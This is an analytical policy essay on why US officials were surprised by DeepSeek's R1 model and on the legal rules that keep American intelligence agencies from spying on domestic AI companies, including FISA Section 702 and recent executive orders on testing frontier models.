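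The agencies may also have failed to gather the public material systematically. That would be consistent with Usher's guess, but no public evidence confirms it.

### Could they understand what was public?

In the same conversation in which Zegart describes Stanford's unsurprised AI faculty, Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist, recalls a meeting in southern California with people from American AI companies. They had been tracking DeepSeek and weren't surprised, but Economy and some of the other China specialists there were. These are only two anecdotes, and people who say afterwards that they saw something coming deserve some suspicion. But in both, the people who knew about AI were the ones who weren't surprised. They didn't need access to secrets, and expertise on China didn't help.

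Usher's interview gives a small example of how easily technical details went wrong. He said that published reports put DeepSeek's chips at about 50,000 H800s, compared with about 500,000 H100s for OpenAI's more recent work. DeepSeek had written in its V3 report that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The 50,000 figure looks like Dylan Patel's guess at how many Hopper chips the company owned in total. An official who took it as the size of the training cluster would have overestimated the cluster by a factor of 24 and missed that V3 was impressive because it was trained on so few chips.

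In late 2025, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government's capacity to understand new technologies was "nascent", had improved during his four years in the White House, and had probably declined since. He also said some senior officials understood AI, including David Cohen at the CIA and Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence. If he is right, the CIA wasn't wholly ignorant. But Buchanan has never worked in an intelligence agency and dealt mainly with the agencies' leaders, so he would have had less chance to see whether the analysts who covered Chinese companies could follow a paper on model design.

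Technical skill was therefore scarce, which probably contributed to the surprise. But the government had the handful of people needed to read DeepSeek's papers.

### Did the knowledge reach anyone senior?

Those people had a short path to the president, so if news of DeepSeek didn't reach the top of the Biden White House, the lack of a channel is a poor explanation. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had created a new White House directorate for technology and national security, and in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* he says he considered it his responsibility to keep up with the subject. Buchanan credits him with listening to the AI team when few others cared.

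More likely, nobody had sent an urgent message. Buchanan describes watching DeepSeek but not warning anyone about it. He regarded R1 as "not that unusual". Experts seldom send urgent warnings about things they find unremarkable, and they may not realise that their superiors will be surprised. This is an inference, but it would explain how the White House could follow a company for 14 months without preparing anyone for its success.

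The Cipher Brief article says senior policymakers professed surprise, but it doesn't name any of them. The public evidence that Biden's senior officials were surprised is therefore weak.

The Pentagon is a clearer example of information not moving up from lower-level staff. The employees who downloaded DeepSeek's code presumably knew that it was useful, but the people responsible for keeping Chinese software off military networks didn't know where it came from. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2025), three Republican senators and one Democrat asked the department in February how many employees had connected to DeepSeek's servers and how its network agency determines which websites and applications are linked to China. DeepSeek had never hidden its nationality, so the department failed to connect two facts that different people within it could easily have found.

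### The belief that China was years behind

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that before DeepSeek "people thought that Chinese AI models were years behind", then realised the gap was only months, according to The Japan Times. Zegart also says Washington thought the United States was "really far ahead" in language models. Axios reported on 28 January that DeepSeek had shaken a consensus that the United States had a strong lead.

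That belief was odd, given OpenAI's estimate that it was four to six months ahead. The estimate was about right. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, or a little over four months, and Mulligan counts five months from the briefing. DeepSeek's preview in November came ten weeks after o1-preview, so the estimate looks somewhat generous to OpenAI by that measure, but a preview is less than a finished model.

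Mulligan said OpenAI hadn't expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to reproduce its reasoning breakthrough. (DeepSeek may not have been first, since Google released its own reasoning model before R1.) Officials who heard that OpenAI was a few months ahead of its competition would naturally have thought of Google or Anthropic. They could go on believing that OpenAI led its American rivals by months and that America led China by years. Those beliefs conflict only if a Chinese company is among OpenAI's closest rivals, and by late November there was public evidence that one was.

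Export controls contributed a lot to the belief that the United States was years ahead of China. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as an effort to stay several generations ahead of China in advanced technology, especially chips and AI. People can easily mistake an aim like this for a fact, particularly after taking expensive measures to achieve it.

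Even someone who fully trusted the controls should have expected DeepSeek to have good chips in 2024. Its parent had stocked up on A100s before Washington restricted them, and the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, was legal to sell to China until October 2023. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that the controls hadn't yet had time to work. A new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver, so the disadvantage grows as Chinese companies' stockpiles age and American companies buy better chips. On this view, the controls would hurt Chinese developers later, but many people wrongly assumed that they were already doing so.

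Buchanan's reaction to Liang's interview fits this pattern. Liang's complaint about chips was good evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek, and the White House found it encouraging. But Liang had also said that DeepSeek was working to get the same results from less computing power. That should have worried the White House, because every gain in efficiency would weaken the controls.

Usher recalls that people in Washington had also been shocked in 2023 by the performance of the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that the Chinese company Huawei released while the US commerce secretary was visiting Beijing. Its processor was more advanced than many of them had thought Chinese factories could make under the controls. The belief in a comfortable lead still lasted for more than a year afterward.

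This explanation has the best support because people with very different interests agree on it. Sacks used DeepSeek to argue that China could advance despite export controls, while the Foundation for American Innovation used it to defend the controls. But "people thought" is vague. Nobody has named the officials who believed the lead was years long or produced a document in which they said so, and Buchanan's team may not have shared the belief.

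### The change of administration

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. Buchanan's colleagues had left, and so had many of the White House's AI experts, who were political appointees under Biden. The Senate didn't confirm a new CIA director until 23 January, or a new Director of National Intelligence until 12 February. Trump's press secretary discussed DeepSeek with the National Security Council only on the morning of her first briefing.

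The handover helps explain that week's basic questions and improvised answers. It also gave both sides a reason to blame each other. The press secretary said the Biden administration "sat on its hands", though Axios pointed out that Biden had restricted China's access to chips to protect the American lead.

The inauguration probably made the response worse, but it came too late to have caused the lack of warning, since V2, the reasoning preview and V3 had all come out before it. The agencies' career analysts don't leave when a president does, and Warner, who had spent the previous four years chairing the committee that oversees the agencies, was still in office. If the agencies had issued a prominent warning in December, thousands of officials and most members of Congress's intelligence committees could have remembered it in January.

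### Priorities, economics and agencies that look outward

The belief in a long lead might not have lasted if some agency had been responsible for testing it. Agencies give most of their people and money to the subjects that presidents rank highest. The Cipher Brief article argues that most collection and analysis still goes to traditional national security threats, and much less to economic competition. It gives no figures, and the agencies don't publish their spending by subject, but the claim is plausible. In 2023 DeepSeek was a hedge fund's subsidiary with a tool for programmers. An analyst who wanted to spend a month on it would have had to explain why it deserved the time more than Chinese missiles did.

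Usher says that intelligence agencies have studied foreign technology and economics for years, but with too little time and money. His think tank calls this work "techno-economic intelligence". The office responsible for it under the Director of National Intelligence was still new when R1 came out. Analysts following Chinese AI companies had to compete for attention with long-established units that covered weapons and armed forces.

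In an opinion article for Fox News, Zegart and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, describe a deeper problem. American spy agencies have historically focused on other countries, they write, and so never developed a robust way to compare American technology with foreign technology. An agency might know a lot about DeepSeek and still be unable to say whether it was two months or two years behind OpenAI, because it didn't know what OpenAI had.

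This mattered less when the government paid for most new technology. Buchanan points out that the Pentagon funded much of the early work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, microprocessors and satellite navigation, so officials understood the American side of the comparison almost automatically. Private companies paid for modern AI, so the government has to find out what it can do by asking them, testing the models they share or waiting for a release.

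The OpenAI briefing shows how fragile this arrangement is. Officials received one company's estimate of its own lead, and OpenAI had good reason to impress them. It also couldn't see its competitors' unreleased models any better than the officials could. A proper estimate would have combined confidential information from several American companies with intelligence on several Chinese ones, and there is no public sign that anyone made one.

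The government had one other source: the safety test results that Biden ordered the leading American developers to share in 2023. These would have been a partial guide to what American models could do. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. The law also limits what intelligence agencies may ask American companies, as the next section explains.

### What the October 2024 memorandum asked for

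Biden had a chance to change the priorities three months before R1. On 24 October he signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which contains his orders to the agencies.

The review of intelligence priorities he ordered focused on protecting American AI from spies and thieves. He gave the National Security Council's staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to complete it. Bloomberg Government reported at the time that he had made rivals' operations against the American AI sector a top intelligence priority.

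The 90 days ran out on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office. If anyone finished the review, the results are secret.

Other orders in the memorandum came closer to the question that DeepSeek raised:

- Biden told his economic adviser to coordinate a study, within 180 days, of the competitive advantage of American AI companies and the risks to it. This is the nearest thing in the public text to a net assessment. He gave the job to economic officials instead of an intelligence agency, and it wasn't due until late April.
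- He told the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep in touch with American technology companies and investors, so as to understand "emerging capabilities". There was no deadline.
- He told the Commerce Department to test at least two advanced models before their release, if the developers agreed. That could work for American companies. The public text contains no matching order to test Chinese models.

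Biden did not order the agencies, in the memorandum's public text, to estimate when a Chinese company might match the best American models. He may have done so in its classified annex, which dealt partly with adversaries' use of AI.

The White House took competition from China seriously. Its officials wrote that competitors were working hard to catch up and that better algorithms were one of the forces driving AI forward. But they also listed "avoiding strategic surprise" among the benefits of American leadership. They treated the lead as protection against surprise, when the danger was that it might be shorter than people thought.

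Trump left NSM-25 in place for more than a year, then rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said Biden's memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the government dependent on single suppliers. This explanation doesn't mention DeepSeek or intelligence failures. But Trump's memorandum does include the order that was missing from the public text in 2024, telling the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection and analysis on foreign AI that threatens the United States, from chips to models and their uses.

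### The case that the alarm was the mistake

Buchanan doesn't accept that R1 was an intelligence failure, and he thinks it didn't deserve the media attention it got. He argues that V3 was the real advance, and that it came from the same kind of efficiency work that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were doing. R1 added reasoning to V3, a step he says nobody should have expected to need much computing.

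DeepSeek's later figures support him on that. Turning V3 into R1 took only about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as making V3.

He also distinguishes between two competitions. In one, companies push the best models further, which takes ever more chips and electricity. In the other, developers who are some way behind learn to reproduce existing abilities more cheaply. DeepSeek did well at the second, but computing power still mattered at the frontier, and Buchanan concludes that Washington should "tighten the screws" on chip exports.

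Later evidence tends to support this view. If R1 had meant that chips no longer mattered or that America had lost its lead, Chinese models should have caught up within a year or so. In late 2026 they were still several months behind by most measures. Rice and Zegart, who are much more critical of the agencies, call DeepSeek a "near-miss" and agree that it was unlikely to give China a lasting advantage.

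Buchanan helped design the chip controls, so he had a strong reason to deny that DeepSeek had discredited them. His argument shows that the panic was excessive, but not that the government was well prepared, though people sometimes use it to support both claims. If anything, it makes the surprise harder to excuse, because if R1 followed naturally from V3 and from trends that specialists already understood, somebody could have told the National Security Council's new staff to expect it.

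R1 surprised many officials, but it only partly meets Langan Riekhof and Lin's two conditions for a technological surprise, which are that it overturns assumptions and provokes a major response. It overturned a great deal for officials who assumed the United States led China by years, but nothing for those who assumed a lead of a few months over everyone. Washington responded by blocking DeepSeek's chatbot on some government computers and opening a review, and it kept its chip controls. This was a much smaller response than the one that followed the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

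The Foundation for American Innovation interprets the episode much as Buchanan does. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes more useful advice from Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND, that policymakers "shouldn't be surprised" when China continues to catch up or makes breakthroughs. An official who follows this advice can still not know which company to watch or when.

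### What a good warning would have said

Suppose an analyst had written to the president's advisers on 30 December 2024, four days after V3 came out, using only public material. An invented but realistic warning might have made these points:

- DeepSeek, a Chinese company, will probably release a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1 within three months. It has already shown a preview, and its V3 report mentions examples from a more advanced version.
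- Anyone will probably be able to download the model, because the company has released its earlier ones openly and says it will continue.
- DeepSeek says V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. The figure is plausible but leaves out research, staff and the purchase of chips. Many people will misread it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI.
- DeepSeek probably obtained many of its chips before the current controls applied. Its success will say little about whether the controls will work in future.
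- We don't know how many chips the company has, whether it smuggled any, or how much it learned from the outputs of American models.

The analyst could have been confident about the model's quality but less confident about its release date. R1 arrived three weeks later.

Such a note was harder to write than it looks in hindsight. An analyst who sent one about DeepSeek might also have sent others that winter about Chinese companies that then did nothing remarkable, and advisers who receive many warnings stop reading them. But by then the case for singling out DeepSeek was unusually good, because the preview alone had supplied the name missing from OpenAI's briefing.

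The warning would have brought only modest gains. It wouldn't have stopped the release, and it probably wouldn't have stopped the market fall. Investors already had the V3 report, and agencies don't share secret forecasts with fund managers.

With a month's notice, the Pentagon could have set a single rule on Chinese chatbots before its staff began using one, and found the DeepSeek code that had been on its workstations since the autumn. Instead, the navy told its people on 24 January not to use DeepSeek, four days before the Pentagon's network agency began to block the site.

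Government testers could have prepared to examine R1 on the day it came out, since anyone could download it. Even a rough early test would have answered Warner's question months before the Commerce Department's first big study of DeepSeek did.

A White House official who already understood the cost figure could also have explained on 28 January what it left out. Politicians argued over export controls for weeks on the assumption that a company had matched OpenAI for $6 million, and an explanation might have calmed some of that argument. The Biden administration was still issuing new chip rules in mid-January, so a warning in December would have reached it in time to reconsider them. The warning could also have reached Trump, because presidents-elect normally receive the daily intelligence briefing.

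### Which explanations the record supports

The public record best supports the explanation that officials mistakenly believed a Chinese company couldn't be close behind. That belief also accounts for the evidence for the other explanations. Few officials could judge DeepSeek's papers for themselves, so most relied on the general view that China was years behind. Those who could judge them saw steady progress and apparently didn't think it needed a warning. No agency had the job of comparing American and Chinese companies. Such a comparison might have exposed the difference between what specialists knew and what everyone else assumed.

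So a lack of technical skill and a failure to pass knowledge upwards probably both contributed, though the evidence from the Pentagon is firmer than that from the CIA or the Biden White House. The change of administration made the last week of January more confused. Too little intelligence collection is the least supported explanation, at least for DeepSeek, which published nearly everything an analyst needed. It would be a much stronger explanation if the surprise had come from a company that kept its methods secret.

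## Why American agencies may not spy on American AI companies

The NSA is allowed to try to read DeepSeek's internal messages to find out how good its next model is. It is not allowed to do the same to OpenAI, so spying can supply only DeepSeek's side of a comparison between the two. Congress, the courts and several presidents developed this legal distinction over almost eighty years. The rules strictly limit secret collection, but agencies may still use what companies publish or agree to share.

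### Where the rules come from

When Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, it denied the agency police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers and any role in internal security. The CIA therefore can't arrest a researcher or force a company to hand over documents. Congress didn't specify what the agency could secretly collect inside the country.

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years. The CIA had also indexed about 300,000 people while looking for foreign influence on the anti-Vietnam War movement. Three American telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams, and the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and tried to ruin him. Some of this surveillance began as a reasonable inquiry into foreigners and ended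 with files on Americans who had no connection to them. Later rules therefore restrict the purpose of collection as well as the methods. The telegraph companies are the nearest precedent for today's AI companies, which also hold the private messages of millions of people.

Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve national-security wiretaps inside the United States. Officials who want an order must identify or describe the target, swear to the facts behind the request and propose ways to limit what they collect about Americans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An American usually counts as an agent only if he or she is knowingly working for a foreign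 power in a way that may involve a crime, so an agency can't get an order just because it wants to know about a laboratory's next model.

President Reagan set the main rules for other kinds of collection in Executive Order 12333, the White House's *United States Intelligence Activities* (1981), which still applies as amended by President Bush in 2008. Much depends on its definition of a US person, which Feldman quotes in full in *The Collection Fallacy*. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, associations made up mostly of them, and any corporation incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the corporation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are therefore US persons.

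Section 2.3 of the order allows agencies to collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The FBI normally does any secret collection of foreign intelligence inside the country. Other agencies may do it when the intelligence is significant, but never to learn about the "domestic activities of United States persons". The order defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and people. Information about a model that a Californian company is training in Texas does not fit that definition, so the CIA has no foreign-intelligence reason to collect secrets about it.

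Section 2.4 requires agencies to use the least intrusive technique that will work, both inside the United States and against US persons abroad. The CIA may not carry out electronic surveillance inside the country except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile bugging. With narrow exceptions, only the FBI may search Americans' property without their consent or follow them in the street.

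Each agency has its own detailed guidelines. Feldman, a law student at Yale, explains that under these guidelines, information generally counts as collected once part of an agency receives it, but not if it only passes through a system or somebody looks at it without saving or using it. Once an agency has collected information, it has to remove identifying details where it can, delete what it no longer needs and limit who sees the rest.

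The Fourth Amendment, which overrides any statute or executive order, forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects companies' private offices and files as well as people's homes. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that it could wiretap domestic groups without a warrant in the name of national security. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* says the prevailing view is that the amendment doesn't protect foreigners abroad.

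Some of these protections are easier to remove than others. A president can rewrite Executive Order 12333 without Congress's approval, and as Feldman notes, the order doesn't give people a right to sue an agency that breaks it. Only Congress can change FISA, which does give people that right.

### Section 702 at the end of 2026

In 2008, Congress added FISA's best-known provision, Section 702, which let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. Every year, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence submitted procedures for this collection to the secret court. Once the court approved them, the government could direct companies to help.

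Under this section, agencies could target only foreigners whom they reasonably believed to be abroad. They could not target a US person anywhere in the world. They also could not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of a particular person in the United States, a practice called reverse targeting.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress couldn't agree on how to renew it. Collection has continued because the court reportedly approved another year of it in March, and existing orders stay in force after the law expires. Those orders end on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

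By late November, lawmakers were arguing over when to pass the renewal. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass a very different law. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics were holding out for major changes. They have long wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for information about Americans.

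If Congress does nothing, the agencies won't gain any new power to watch American laboratories, and they may find it harder to watch Chinese ones. From March, they would generally need a separate order for each target whose messages they collect from companies in the United States, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That is easy to show for the Chinese army but may be difficult for a privately owned company such as DeepSeek. The NSA could still intercept messages abroad, since FISA mainly covers collection inside the United States.

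The part of FISA that expired had also required agencies to get a court order before targeting an American abroad. They now appear to fall back on Executive Order 12333, under which the attorney general can approve such surveillance alone. An American researcher at a conference in Singapore may therefore have somewhat weaker protection than before June.

The Congressional Research Service reports that six days before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order covering the gap. Such an order would test how far a president can go without Congress.

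### What agencies may still do

An agency can learn a good deal about American AI without breaking any of these rules.

- It may read papers, patents, company records and anything else that is public. The Pentagon's manual for its intelligence units counts information that anyone can buy as public too.
- It may use American models. Under interim guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024, an agency that acquires a commercial model has not thereby "collected" the personal data used to train it.
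- It may ask. Section 2.3 allows agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned, and a company can give consent.
- The FBI may investigate foreign spies and the Americans who help them, including inside an AI company.
- An agency that is lawfully targeting a foreigner may pick up information about Americans along the way. This is incidental collection, and the agency may keep and use the information under its handling rules.

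Under section 2.3, agencies may keep information from satellite images only if they weren't directing the satellite at specific US persons. An agency can't simply order images of an American company's data centre to count its cooling units, although it may do so over China. It may, however, read what Epoch AI publishes about American sites using commercial images.

### How the rules work in practice

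If the CIA wants to know what an American laboratory has trained but not yet released, it may test the company's public models, study its papers and ask its executives. Even if the executives decline to answer, it can't tap the company's phones, break into its servers or recruit an engineer to report in secret. The order also forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what they may not do themselves, so the CIA can't pass the job to a friendly foreign service. It can't use the FBI for this either. When the FBI gathers foreign intelligence that doesn't involve crime or a security threat, it is supposed to deal with Americans openly and with their consent as far as practicable.

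The rules change if an employee of the laboratory is passing secrets to China, because this is counterintelligence, which the FBI leads. Agents can ask the secret court for an order if they have probable cause to believe that the employee is knowingly spying for the Chinese state. If the secrets are going to a private company with no tie to the state, agents would probably use an ordinary criminal warrant for theft of trade secrets. The CIA and the NSA can follow the Chinese side abroad. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking confidential files about Google's AI systems while working with Chinese firms. Investigators in such a case will see some of the laboratory's secrets, usually with its help, but they can't use the case as an excuse to survey its research in general.

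If the NSA is lawfully reading DeepSeek's messages and finds one from an engineer who describes an unreleased American model, that is incidental collection. The NSA can keep the message as foreign intelligence because it is evidence of what DeepSeek knows and possibly of a theft. Its report would normally replace the American company's name with a phrase such as "a US company". A reader who needs the name has to ask for it, a step known as unmasking. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence bill also known as S. 4615, would write rules for unmasking into law and require every request to give a written, factual reason why each recipient needs to know the name.

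An analyst could use that message to compare American and Chinese models, but it would be weak evidence, since a rival's engineer may be guessing. The NSA also can't keep reading DeepSeek's messages to learn more about the American company, since that would defeat the purpose of the ban on reverse targeting even where the ban doesn't formally apply. Searching the stored messages for the company's name is legally disputed too. One federal appeals court suggested in 2019 that searching Section 702 data for Americans may need its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, and a lower court ruled in 2024 that it generally requires a warrant, but the secret court has rejected that argument.

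*The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing from the civil-liberties group EPIC, puts the word "incidentally" in quotation marks. The scepticism is fair, because an agency that collects foreigners' messages on a large scale knows that it will capture many Americans' messages too, even if it doesn't know whose.

If a Chinese developer has a subsidiary in Delaware, the parent company in China is a foreign target, but the subsidiary is a US person because it is incorporated in the United States, even if a private foreign company owns it. Under Executive Order 12333, the subsidiary would lose that status if the Chinese government directed and controlled it. Under FISA, the Chinese government would also have to acknowledge that control openly. The NSA could read what the subsidiary sends to its parent by targeting the parent, but it would need a court order to target the subsidiary.

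Legal protection depends on where a company is incorporated. Under the Pentagon's manual, a subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a US person even if an American company owns all of it. An American laboratory's British subsidiary therefore has less formal protection than a Chinese laboratory's American subsidiary, though an agency still couldn't use the British subsidiary to spy on the parent's work in the United States.

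Finally, a Chinese developer might rent chips from an American cloud company to train a model. Section 702 was designed for this arrangement, in which a foreigner abroad has data stored on an American company's machines. The cloud company is a US person, but the NSA is not targeting it. Until March 2027, the government can direct the cloud company to help if the existing court approval covers such a target. After that, unless Congress acts, officials would have to persuade a judge that the developer is a foreign power or its agent.

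American privacy law generally forbids cloud companies from giving the government customers' data or records without legal process, and customers can sue if they do. The law makes exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company's own property. The property exception would probably cover an AI company that reports fraudulent accounts used to copy its model, but it would not cover a cloud company that is merely curious about a Chinese customer's training run.

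### Why agencies may not spy for American companies

The law also limits when agencies may collect foreign companies' secrets. President Biden's *Executive Order 14086 Enhancing Safeguards of U.S. SIGINT Activities* (2022) sets the current rule, which bars signals intelligence agencies from collecting foreign companies' private commercial information or trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. Agencies may collect this information only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners.

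Whether an agency may lawfully collect a document depends on its purpose. The NSA may lawfully intercept DeepSeek's unpublished training method to estimate how soon China's army might have a better model, but not to help OpenAI build a cheaper one. Under an earlier version of the rule, from 2014, finding breaches of trade rules or sanctions does not count as seeking a competitive advantage. On that reading, the NSA could go through a Chinese company's invoices to look for smuggled chips.

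The line between national security and commercial advantage is harder to draw in AI than in most industries, because officials describe the commercial success of American AI companies as a matter of national security. An official could argue that anything that keeps OpenAI ahead of DeepSeek protects the country. If the agencies accepted that argument, the ban would prohibit very little. It is safer for them to distinguish between warning an American company that a rival is attacking it, which protects the company, and explaining how the rival's new model works, which helps the company compete. A warning can also help a company compete, though, and later proposals for sharing intelligence with AI companies have to deal with that problem.

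The ban also has practical advantages for the agencies. If they gave stolen designs to American companies, every foreign customer would have reason to suspect those companies' products, and the government would have to choose which companies to favour.

### What the missing American half costs

Comparisons by release date leave out how long each company held its finished model back. To estimate the real gap, an analyst has to correct for the delay on both sides:

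real gap ≈ gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released four months earlier. If the American company held its model back for five months and the Chinese company held its model back for one, the real gap is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 months. If the delays were reversed, the gap would be zero. American agencies can try to discover the Chinese delay by spying, but they have to ask the American company about its own.

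This missing information had little to do with Washington's failure to expect R1 in January 2025, but it matters more when companies withhold their best models from the public, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. An agency that compared a secret Chinese model with the best American model on public sale could announce that China had taken the lead when it was still well behind. That false alarm could lead a president to cut safety tests or rush export controls.

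Analysts can legally talk to engineers at American AI companies, and businesspeople have long talked to the CIA voluntarily about what they see abroad. But analysts can easily conclude that these conversations aren't worth the trouble. An analyst who takes notes on a frank conversation with an engineer may have collected information about a US person, and a careful agency will want a lawyer to look at it. The analyst often can't explain what secret report prompted the question. The company has reasons to exaggerate its lead if it wants government contracts, and to stay quiet if it fears a leak or a new regulation.

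The guidelines can also limit the agencies' own technical skills. Feldman argues that rules written for searchable databases make little sense for AI models, which don't store separate records that can be looked up or deleted. Yet an agency that trains a model further on information about US persons must follow all the rules on keeping, searching and sharing that information. He expects cautious agencies to avoid building their own models and instead buy commercial ones, which are harder for them to inspect. If he is right, they will have fewer people who understand how such models work, the expertise that was scarce when R1 came out.

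The civil-liberties case for the rules outweighs these drawbacks. An AI company's servers contain the medical questions, business plans and political opinions of hundreds of millions of people, and an agency that broke in to study a model would have access to those too. It could also help an administration punish companies that had displeased it or favour their competitors. In the 1960s, the agencies had many good reasons for their first steps into domestic spying, but secrecy made it hard for anyone to notice when those reasons no longer applied.

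Spying would also be an excessive way to get the information. For a basic comparison, the government needs to know roughly what a company's best model can do, when the company finished it and how much computing it took. The company could report all of that on one page. Biden's 2023 order on safety tests, since revoked, also required developers to report on their training, under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. A similar rule, with clear limits and open to challenge in court, would supply most of what a net assessment needs without an intelligence agency having to collect it.

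### The voluntary route under Executive Order 14409

Trump chose a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which required officials to create two things within 60 days.

The first was a secret set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary agreement with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the definition. If it does, the company can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can let the government help choose those partners. The arrangement must include protections for the company's secrets, and the order forbids using this part to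 create a compulsory licence.

The NSA does this work with the companies' consent, which makes it lawful under the 1981 rules. Even so, it is a considerable change that an agency best known for intercepting foreigners' messages now decides which American products need special attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that civilian testers at the Commerce Department had already arranged to examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before and after release. Under the new order, the testers' parent agency, NIST, is only consulted on the framework.

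By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models, and the White House was pressing Meta to join (Hale, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, 2026). Officials finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October.

That secrecy is the main complaint of Merve Hickok, who heads the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she accepts that publishing the tests would help adversaries work out what the government can detect. But she objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that outside researchers can't check whether the NSA treats companies consistently. She would have preferred a public standard run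 by the civilian testers.

Hickok also cites reports that the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If it did, the request didn't cover every assessment, because CAISI published its study of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. The public may get regular official reports on Chinese models and none on American ones.

Smaller companies have a different complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the biggest developers have read the review framework's rules, while developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework.

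Others doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. A commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it works as a compulsory approval system. The evidence is that within weeks of the order, the administration had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Conner (2026) reached a similar view in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

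The NSA may look at American AI companies' models because the companies agree to it, but an agreement means less if a company expects trouble for refusing. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security firm Black Duck argues that a voluntary scheme is "the legal ceiling" for a president acting without Congress, because no existing national-security law clearly lets the government demand a company's model. Biden's reporting rule suggests that a president may be able to require slightly more, at least information about models, but no court ever ruled on it.

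The order only partly helps agencies compare American AI with Chinese AI. The NSA could run the same secret tests on American models and Chinese open-weight ones, which would give it a better comparison of cyber skills than any public study. But the tests don't cover general ability, and the order doesn't cover companies' training methods or computing. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release date, so a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers has no date to count from. Companies can also negotiate limits on how the government uses their models, which might prevent agencies from using what they learn to compare the two countries. The Congressional Research Service adds that a collection of sensitive details about several companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

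### Proposals to tighten the foreign focus

While the White House was bringing the NSA closer to American AI companies, senators were trying to limit other parts of the intelligence community in their dealings with Americans in general. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent the yearly intelligence bill, S. 4615, to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. The existing rules stay in force unless Congress passes it. Congress has usually passed these bills as part of the defence bill, to which Rounds also hoped to attach Section 702.

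Section 308 would apply the CIA's 1947 restriction to the Director of National Intelligence, who would have no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers and no internal security functions. The director doesn't have these powers now, so the change would mainly prevent a future president or director from claiming them. It would also mean that any new office for comparing American and Chinese AI couldn't force an American company to answer its questions if the office worked for the director.

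Section 506 is stricter. It covers the Office of Intelligence and Analysis at the Department of Homeland Security, the member of the intelligence community that deals most with states, cities and private companies. The office would have to concentrate on foreign threats. It could no longer collect information "targeting any United States person" and could not collect anything in secret.

That ban has no exception for consent or public information. Another paragraph tells the office's staff to share information with the private sector, so the senators presumably don't mean to stop them from talking to AI companies. But a cautious lawyer could read the ban as covering a list of questions about a company's own models. If Congress wants the office to keep asking such questions, it would be wise to add that exception.

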